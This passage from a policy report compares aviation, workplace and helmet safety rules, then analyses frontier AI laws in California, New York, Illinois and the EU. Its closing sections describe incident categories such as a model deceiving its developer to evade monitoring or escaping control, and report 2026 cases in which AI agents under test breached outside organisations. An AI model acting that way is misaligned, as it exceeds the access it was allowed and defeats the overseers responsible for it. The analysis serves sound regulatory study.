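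The Überlingen collision also exposed a weakness in the TCAS software, which could reverse its advice during an encounter but did not do so when both aircraft descended. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009) describes a later version that improved the reversal logic and replaced an instruction that pilots sometimes misread. The European Union required this version on existing airliners from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision, whereas changing the instructions to pilots took 16 months.

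### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A device shook the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain pulled the column back instead of pushing it forward, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground.

In August 2010 Congress required every airline pilot, including co-pilots, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. Co-pilots could previously start with about 250. The FAA put the requirement into effect in mid-2013, with lower minimums for former military pilots (750 hours) and graduates of approved aviation degree programs (1,000 or 1,250).

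Critics point out that both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed. So did the pilots in the two previous fatal regional airline crashes that investigators blamed mainly on the crew, at Kirksville in 2004 and Lexington in 2006. But the Colgan captain had about 600 hours when the airline hired him in 2005, so the rule would have delayed his hiring. We can't know whether more time in small aircraft would have taught him to recover from a stall in a large one.

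The Pilot Source Study, a series of papers by American university researchers, compared pilots' backgrounds with their performance in regional airline training. Its 2010 paper covered 2,156 pilots hired between 2005 and 2009. Pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours, flight instructors, and graduates of accredited aviation programmes did best. In a later round, pilots hired after the law took effect had more training difficulties than those hired before it.

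These results count against the idea that more hours always make a better recruit. They do not show that hours are harmful, because airlines had hired many of the strongest candidates early, and those who applied with more hours may have differed in other ways. Airlines also had fewer qualified candidates to choose from after the law. Success in training is also only a proxy for accidents, the outcome that matters.

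Defenders emphasise the safety record. From the Colgan crash until January 2025, only two passengers died in accidents on scheduled US airlines, one in 2018 after an engine failure and one in 2019 after an aircraft overran a runway in Alaska. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, credits the 2010 law with cutting airline deaths by more than 99 per cent.

However, the run without a major passenger crash began more than four years before the 1,500-hour rule took effect. Other changes came at about the same time as the rule, including stricter limits on pilots' working hours and better training in stall recovery, and each could have prevented a crash like Colgan's.

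If crew error had caused one fatal regional crash every two years before the rule, and that rate had continued, the chance of having none between mid-2013 and January 2025 would be less than 1 per cent, so safety probably did improve. But by the formula in the first section, detecting even a halving of that rate would take about 94 years of data on each side of the rule. More years of data would still not separate the effect of the hours requirement from that of the other reforms.

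The co-pilot of an Atlas Air cargo jet that crashed in Texas in 2019 had about 5,000 flight hours, but he had repeatedly failed training at earlier employers, and Atlas did not have his full record. Investigators blamed the crash mainly on his reaction after the crew accidentally switched the aircraft into a climb mode. A complete training history might have been a better guide to his ability than a higher minimum of hours.

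Critics want to replace some of the required flight hours with structured training, especially in simulators, where pilots can safely practise stalls and work as a crew. Pilots building hours often teach beginners in small aircraft in good weather, which gives them little practice in either. Regional airlines also blame the rule for a shortage of pilots and for lost flights to small towns. If travellers drive instead, the rule could increase road deaths. Defenders answer that experience teaches judgement that a simulator cannot, and that airlines have a financial interest in cheaper recruits. In 2022 the FAA refused Republic Airways' request to hire graduates of its own programme with 750 hours, and Congress kept the requirement in 2024.

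The case for structured training seems stronger than the case for setting the minimum at 1,500 hours, but the evidence is too weak to show what lowering the minimum would do. Unlike American fishing crews, airline pilots must also return regularly for training and tests, however much experience they had when hired.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed shortcomings in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. It made 50 recommendations.

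The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because its software withholds such instructions at low altitude, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). An aircraft about to land has little room to descend, so a late instruction could cause another accident.

A different technology, ADS-B In, could have warned the airliner's crew earlier. It receives the position broadcasts that aircraft in busy airspace must already send using ADS-B Out, but aircraft do not have to carry it. NTSB modelling suggests that an alert based on ADS-B In could have come 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. Funk (2026) reports in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the helicopter was not using ADS-B Out because of security concerns, although it was on a training flight.

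In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 and restrict military exemptions from broadcasting. The Pentagon withdrew its support shortly before the House voted in February 2026, citing costs and security. The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*. Opponents objected that the bill dealt with only one of the NTSB's main recommendations and tied aviation to a single technology.

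The House later passed its own ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The bill also covers helicopter routes and controller training, and the NTSB said an amended version would address its recommendations. Victims' families replied that some of the equipment the bill relied on was not ready for sale, so airlines would ask for exemptions. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the bill allowed portable receivers as an alternative for some aircraft, and that ALPA wanted a fuller requirement for airliners.

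On 17 November 2026, lawmakers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft wherever ADS-B Out is already mandatory. They had not settled the military provisions, and both chambers still had to approve a final bill. Senator Ted Cruz said he expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

An accident investigation can identify a missing precaution from a single crash, before there are enough crashes to measure a trend. Getting the equipment onto every aircraft takes much longer. TAWS became compulsory on all American airliners more than nine years after Cali. AP's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that the NTSB had spent decades recommending systems that show pilots nearby traffic before the Washington collision.

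## Which rules reduced harm, and how long the effects lasted

The table compares the main results of the six cases. It has nine rows because the rules for road vehicles and airliners had such different effects.

| Rule | Type | Outcome | Size of effect | Strength of design | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1852 Act | Inspection, with licences and equipment | Boiler explosions per person-mile | −71% | Medium: time series without a comparison group | Rate still low in 1860, when the series ends |
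| Fishing boats, 1988 Act | Equipment and training | Share of people aboard lost Alaskan boats who died | Down by half to three quarters | Weak: series begins after the first requirements | Still lower in 1998; trained skills faded within months |
| Workplace inspections | Inspection | Serious injuries | −9% per inspection | Strong: lottery | Fairly good evidence for two to three years, weak for five |
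| Needlesticks, 2000 Act | Equipment | Injuries to hospital staff | −23% to −38% | Weak to medium: before and after, with surgery as a rough comparison | Level in Massachusetts since about 2010 |
| Stability control in cars | Equipment | Occupant deaths in equipped vehicles | About −27% | Medium: same models with and without it | Total benefit grows as old cars are replaced |
| Periodic car inspections | Inspection | Accidents; deaths from vehicle failure | None detected | Medium: individual records; synthetic control | No rise in deaths within five years of repeal |
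| Electronic logs in trucks | Equipment | Crashes | None detected | Medium: large companies as comparison | Unknown |
| Terrain warnings in airliners | Equipment | Fatal crashes into terrain per flight | −94% in 20 years, partly from better navigation | Weak: long-term trend | No sign of fading |
| 1,500 hours for airline pilots | Training | Fatal crashes | Unknown | Too few crashes to tell | Unknown |

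Equipment rules have the best record. Safety needles, stability control and terrain warnings probably all reduced the harm they target, and there is little sign that the benefit faded. The exception is the electronic log, which records a driver's hours but does not intervene when a truck is about to crash.

Inspection rules have a mixed record, probably because inspectors can prevent only harm caused by faults they can find. The 1852 inspections covered the main causes of boiler explosions, whereas vehicle inspections cover defects that contribute to few crashes. Training rules have the weakest record, because no study has convincingly shown that the rules for fishing crews or pilots saved lives.

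The largest effects in the table mostly come from the weakest designs and may include the effects of other improvements, such as better navigation and longer fishing seasons, so this ranking needs some caution. The lottery is the strongest design, but it measures only the effect of an additional inspection. The evidence for equipment is best where researchers could compare devices, as they did for stability control and needles.

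These cases are also not a random sample of statutes. Researchers favour rules that took effect, left good records and dealt with a harm common enough to measure. Many of the fishing boat requirements that Congress enacted after 2010 never took effect, so nobody can measure their effects. An evidence map of research in developed countries, *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, found 28 studies of effects. Of these, 21 dealt with inspections, two with training and only one with the setting of standards, so this research offers little evidence on whether new rules work.

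### Pooled evidence on enforcement

Reviews that combine many studies rely less on famous cases, although the main ones cover only workplaces. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 23 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, and rated the evidence as low or very low quality. In the one randomised trial that counted injuries, inspected workplaces had 1.04 times the injury rate of the others after an average of 21 months. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.90 to 1.21, so the trial could not rule out a fall as large as the one later measured in the federal lottery.

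A non-randomised study of 818 workplaces, almost certainly the California study that compared 409 pairs, gave an injury ratio of 0.87 after two years and 0.77 after four. Mischke and colleagues concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, which would mean the effect grew rather than faded. But the confidence intervals (0.75 to 1.02 and 0.64 to 0.92) overlap so much that the effect may not have grown at all. The only other long-term evidence in their review was a study of truck crashes.

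Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled 12 studies and found 25 per cent fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, with an interval from 3 to 43 per cent. The results varied enormously, and over 99 per cent of the variation reflected differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular inspection programme. The two newest studies, one of them the federal lottery analysis, together showed an 11 per cent fall. Schubert and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Dyreborg and others, which linked enforcement to 5 per cent lower odds of an accident over follow-ups of three years or more. For a typical inspection, a fall of 5 to 11 per cent is more credible than one of 25 per cent.

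Inspections appear to reduce injuries more when they lead to penalties. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 43 studies and found strong evidence in three of nine areas. A summary by the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research centre where Tompa works, describes strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. Part of this difference may arise because inspectors issue penalties where they find hazards, and those workplaces have more injuries to prevent.

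The same review found moderate evidence that new safety laws did not reduce injuries. Of the pooled results, this one counts most directly against narrow statutes, but Tompa warned against concluding that new laws are unnecessary. Some of the laws added little protection where rules were already extensive, and some studies may have measured injuries too early. *Active behaviour change safety interventions in the construction industry* reports that a review of construction safety by van der Molen and others also found no evidence that new legislation alone reduced injuries.

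Workplace smoking bans had much clearer effects. Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that the bans reduced exposure to second-hand smoke and moderate evidence that they reduced respiratory symptoms. Tompa suggests that the bans worked because the duty was clear and directly linked to the harm, and because anyone could see whether a workplace was complying.

### Training changes behaviour more than injuries

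Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, considered only randomised trials and kept effects on behaviour separate from effects on health. They expressed each effect in standard deviations:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the untrained group) / standard deviation

A positive number means the trained group did better. The median effect on behaviour, from six studies of adequate quality, was 1.09. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained worker behaved more safely than about 86 per cent of untrained workers. The median effect on injuries, illnesses and symptoms, from five studies, was −0.04, which is practically zero.

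Safer behaviour may still reduce harm despite these results. In many of the trials, people learned how to set up a desk and computer, and researchers measured their muscle pain within a few months. Most courses were a single session, often under an hour. The trials did not measure survival in an emergency, which is the purpose of drills on fishing boats. But the gap between the training's effects on behaviour and on health is a good reason not to treat course attendance, or even safer habits, as evidence of fewer injuries.

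### Why effects fade

A rule's effects can fade for at least four reasons. People forget what they learned, they become less afraid of inspections, they neglect or bypass equipment, or the hazard changes but the rule stays the same. Each needs a different remedy.

Forgetting is the easiest to measure. Like trained fishing crews, people who learn CPR (the chest compressions and breaths given after a cardiac arrest) often lose some of their skill within months. In *Knowledge and psychomotor skills of nursing students in North Cyprus*, students' average scores fell from 18.4 out of 21 one month after training to 13.8 after six months, and the share who pressed the chest with the right force fell from 89 to 50 per cent.

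*The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students that found 90 per cent retention after one month, 74 per cent after 18 months and 61 per cent after 42. That study compared different students at a single point in time, so the groups may have started with different skills. The figures are still close to those for fishing crews after similar intervals.

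The decline is not always so steep. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a meta-analysis, found that pupils kept their skills for at least two to four months and that later declines were not statistically significant. But *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* studied first-aiders who renewed their certificates every two years and found that many of their skills fell to arguably unacceptable levels before renewal, some within 30 days.

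More frequent practice seems to help people retain CPR skills. In *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that people generally retained skills better after spaced sessions than after a single one. Several of the studies had a moderate risk of bias, and better performance on a manikin does not show that more patients survive.

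The effect of fearing an inspection is harder to separate from the effect of the repairs that follow one, though repairs should last longer. The effect Li and Singleton found at OSHA's cut-off disappeared after a year, which suggests it came more from managers' caution than from repairs. Mischke and colleagues found a similar pattern in small firms, where penalties could reduce injuries or improve compliance in the short term but not the medium term. Workers interviewed in some of the studies said employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead inspectors.

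Inspecting more often may not fully restore the effect. Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that the first inspection improves compliance much more than later ones do. Perhaps the first inspector finds most of the obvious hazards, or managers learn how much they have to fear from inspections.

Rules that require safety equipment lose their effect in a different way. An immersion suit can deteriorate in its bag, and a nurse may not close the sheath on a needle. NHTSA's *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal* shows that some motorcyclists nominally followed the helmet law while wearing helmets that gave little protection. Nearly every rider wore some kind of helmet in both 1993 and 1998, but the share whose helmets did not meet the federal standard rose from 15 to 35 per cent. A survey that recorded only whether riders wore helmets would have missed this change.

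A changing hazard can make a rule less useful even if everyone follows it. Surgery now accounts for a larger share of needle injuries, and safety needles do little to prevent those. Cars have become more reliable, so inspectors have fewer defects to find. Schubert and colleagues warn that remote and decentralised work may reduce the effect of workplace inspections, because hazards become harder to see. Stricter enforcement will not solve this problem, so the rule has to change, as it did when the FAA replaced the first ground-proximity warnings with a system that could detect a mountain ahead.

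### What happened after states weakened helmet laws

Repealing an old rule can show whether it was still working. If it was, harm should rise above what it would have been had the rule stayed in place. By 1975 almost all American states required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, but many later weakened their laws. From July 2000, Florida exempted riders aged 21 or over who had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. Helmet use fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 53 per cent.

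NHTSA reports that deaths were 24 per cent higher than expected from the growth in registered motorcycles. It got this figure by comparing the 301 deaths in 2002 with an expected yearly average of 242 for the 30 months after the repeal. The actual average for those months was 280, only 16 per cent above the expected number. Deaths had also begun to rise in the first half of 2000, before the repeal took effect, so the repeal cannot explain the whole increase.

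The case fatality rate is a better measure, because helmets protect people in crashes and more riding should not by itself make each crash deadlier. *Florida's weakened motorcycle helmet law* (Kyrychenko and McCartt, 2006) found that deaths per 1,000 motorcyclists in crashes rose from 30.8 in 1998–99 to 38.8 in 2001–02. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk of death was 25 per cent higher than expected, equivalent to 117 additional deaths in two years. Hospital records support this finding. Admissions of motorcyclists rose by 40 per cent in the 30 months after the change, but admissions for head injuries rose by more than 80 per cent.

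Riders under 21 still had to wear helmets, but among those killed in that age group, the share without a helmet rose from 26 to 45 per cent. Kyrychenko and McCartt consider laws that cover only young riders largely unenforceable. Exempting some people from a rule can therefore weaken it for the people it still covers.

Michigan weakened its motorcycle helmet law in April 2012. *The impact of Michigan's partial repeal of the universal motorcycle helmet law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) compared the 12 months before and after the change. Helmet use fell, but the overall fatality rate did not change (Insurance Journal, 2016). Head injuries among riders in hospital rose by 14 per cent (HealthDay, *Partial repeal of motorcycle helmet law had unwanted effects*).

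Michigan's helmet law may still have been preventing deaths when it was repealed, even though the fatality rate did not change afterwards. By the formula in the first section, a state with 100 motorcyclist deaths a year would need about three years of data before and after the repeal to detect a 25 per cent rise. Carter and colleagues also found that riding without a helmet doubled the odds of death in a crash and tripled the odds of a head injury. An earlier study of one Michigan hospital, described in Fox News' *Head injuries climb after Michigan repeals helmet law*, found that deaths in the hospital tripled over three years. The statewide study is more reliable, because one hospital sees few deaths and its mix of patients can change.

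Michigan's doubled odds also help estimate how much protection Florida's law had lost. Because deaths are rare in crashes, doubled odds mean roughly doubled risk. If the substandard helmets gave no protection, the share of unprotected riders rose from 35 to 53 per cent, and deaths per crash should have risen by about 13 per cent (1.53 / 1.35). If they protected riders as well as proper helmets, the unprotected share rose from almost zero to 47 per cent, and deaths per crash should have risen by about 47 per cent. The actual increase of about 25 per cent lies between the two, so Florida's law was probably still saving lives in 2000, but fewer than it would have if everyone had worn a proper helmet.

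Reinstating a law may not immediately restore the old death rate. Louisiana repealed its helmet law in 1999 and reinstated it in 2004, but the fatality rate did not return to its earlier level, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*. Motorcycle deaths were rising nationally until 2007–2008, which may explain the result more than the law does.

### How often a fading rule needs renewal

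A simple model shows how the speed of fading affects the benefit of renewal. It is an illustration and is not fitted to data. Suppose an inspection or course reduces harm by 10 per cent at first, and the reduction then shrinks exponentially:

reduction after t years = 10% × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time constant, the number of years it takes the reduction to shrink to about 37 per cent of its initial size. If each renewal restores the full 10 per cent, the average reduction with a renewal every T years is

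average reduction = 10% × (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

| Time between renewals | Average reduction, τ = 3 years | Average reduction, τ = 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| 2 years | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| 10 years | 2.9% | 7.9% |

If the effect fades with a time constant of three years, yearly renewal reduces harm by 8.5 per cent and renewal every five years reduces it by 4.9 per cent. If the effect fades much more slowly, as it might with well-maintained equipment, renewal every five years reduces harm by slightly more than 8.5 per cent.

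An agency such as OSHA, which can visit only a small fraction of workplaces, can prevent more injuries by visiting more workplaces than by returning often to the same ones, even if the effect of a visit fades quickly. Suppose an inspector can make five visits in five years and the effect fades with a time constant of three years. Visiting one workplace every year reduces its injuries by an average of 8.5 per cent. Visiting five workplaces once each reduces injuries at all five by 4.9 per cent, which prevents almost three times as many injuries if the workplaces are equally dangerous. The advantage is larger if first inspections have the most effect, as Tompa and colleagues found for compliance. In a sector with a handful of sites, inspectors can visit them all every year, and less frequent visits would only let the effect fade.

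## Frontier AI laws: what they require and what harm data they produce

Frontier AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require companies that train the most capable models to write safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the state laws names a specific safeguard or requires training, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. The incident reports will stay confidential, and the states' definition of an incident leaves out most events in which nobody is hurt.

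### Whom the laws cover

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) copy most of SB 53's definitions. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026).

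In all three states, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
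|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

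These state penalties apply only to large developers. For the smallest of these, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no penalty under these provisions if they don't.

Earlier versions of the bills were stricter. One version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to develop, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law doesn't require audits. New York's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts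 New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws through a White House executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so a court or Congress would have to override the states. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but another California law, passed in September 2026, still describes SB 53 as existing law.

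All three states also allow for federal rules to take the place of state requirements. California and New York may let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois offers a broader exemption but requires the federal rules to match its audit and risk assessment duties too, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The company's own safety plan

Each state law mainly requires companies to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the plan must address. They include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The plan must also cover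 risks from the company's internal use of its models, such as a model evading oversight.

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk or a test that a model must pass.

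A large developer can be liable for breaking its own plan, so a specific safeguard becomes binding if the developer has promised it there. But the developer can change the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state laws do not give officials the power to reject the change, so each developer decides which specific safeguards its plan makes binding.

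Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model. For smaller developers, the report covers basics such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can set a different reasonable schedule in California, but need the state's agreement to do so in New York.

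All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement identifying their major owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation, but New York's Act has no equivalent protection.

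### Duties by type

The table sorts the main duties into the categories from earlier cases. A safeguard, such as a control that prevents a test agent from reaching the internet, is the AI counterpart of safety equipment.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Follow own plan; none named | Follow own plan; none named | Follow own plan; none named | Reduce risks and secure the model; voluntary code lists some security measures |
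| Inspection or audit | None | None | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Model testing by the company; code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases |
| Training | None | None | None | General duty of staff AI literacy in the 2024 text |
| Disclosure | Safety plan, model reports, internal-risk summaries | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York, plus redacted audit report | Technical documents for regulators and customers |
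| Incident reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |

The state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety plan. The first three violations concern information, and only the last directly concerns how the company controls its models.

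No state frontier AI law requires staff to take a course, practise for an emergency or hold a licence. The closest provisions are in California and Illinois, which both require that certain employees be told about their rights. Illinois also requires auditors to show that they are competent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies to take steps to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, but it did not prescribe a course or test.

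### Outside audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for safety plans and disclosure, including whether it has followed its own plan.

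The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. Under the 1838 Act, steamboat owners also paid their inspectors and could seek out lenient ones, but that Act had no comparable conflict-of-interest rules.

The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material violations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for further access, but the company may still redact what they see.

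An Illinois audit therefore mainly checks compliance. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model, and a company with a weak safety plan could pass by following it.

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires companies to hire one. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, independence and security, and set out procedures for suspending approval. The law expressly does not require AI companies to use these organisations, but a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit under the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit.

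The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or carry out covered audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register.

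CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the two bills together. Sen. Jerry McNerney called his bill, SB 813, the first framework of its kind in the country in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California's register will open a year after Illinois's audits begin, so the first Illinois auditors will start work without it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also accepted the idea of an outside auditor in the White House accord of September 2026, which they signed alongside President Trump. The accord covers internal controls and a board committee as well. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so it adds no duties to the table above.

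### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add models below that level. Companies that provide these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

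The Act's duty to reduce risk is closer to an equipment rule than anything in the state laws, because a company cannot satisfy it by following a weak plan of its own. But the Act does not specify which safeguards companies must use. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists security measures such as multi-factor authentication, although companies may use others that achieve the same purpose. These measures are the closest the European or state rules come to naming specific equipment. They mainly protect the model against theft and tampering and don't directly control what it does.

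Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident" for reporting. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
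- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

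This definition leaves out many serious events. If thieves stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt, and the thieves might have had the model for months by then. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $100 million in damage, the attack would not qualify either, on the most natural reading, unless someone was killed or injured or the model had deceived its developer. Only the deception category can cover an event that causes no harm.

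The employee protections in SB 53 use a slightly wider definition, which includes tampering with model weights that causes property damage. This affects which employees the law protects but does not widen the company's duty to report.

The EU's definition is broader and has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the code, companies should also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models.

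### Who sees the reports

California requires a developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

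The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Companies have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act's duty to report incidents does not require anyone to publish the reports.

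The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but each state will produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. California's summaries are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on reports under the code.

The summaries will be hard to use for research. So few companies are large frontier developers that officials may have to remove most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. A developer may also have to report the same incident to all three states, and researchers may be unable to tell that the anonymised entries describe one event.

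The laws also do not require companies to report exposure, such as the number of people using a model or the hours that AI agents spend working. If incident reports doubled in a year, officials could not tell from them whether the models had become more dangerous or people were using them twice as much. Crash reports for automated vehicles have the same problem when a company does not publish its mileage. The basic AI incident report covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but it does not require the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage.

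New York can fix some of this without a new statute, because its office may adopt rules requiring more information, including after an incident. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the review does not cover the definition of an incident.

### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents being tested reached computer systems outside the tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

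On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

The victim made the first of these incidents public, and the companies that had trained the models disclosed the other two. It is unclear whether those companies followed a written policy or decided case by case. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a reporting law prompted any of these disclosures. But California's reports are confidential, so the state may have received some that the public does not know about.

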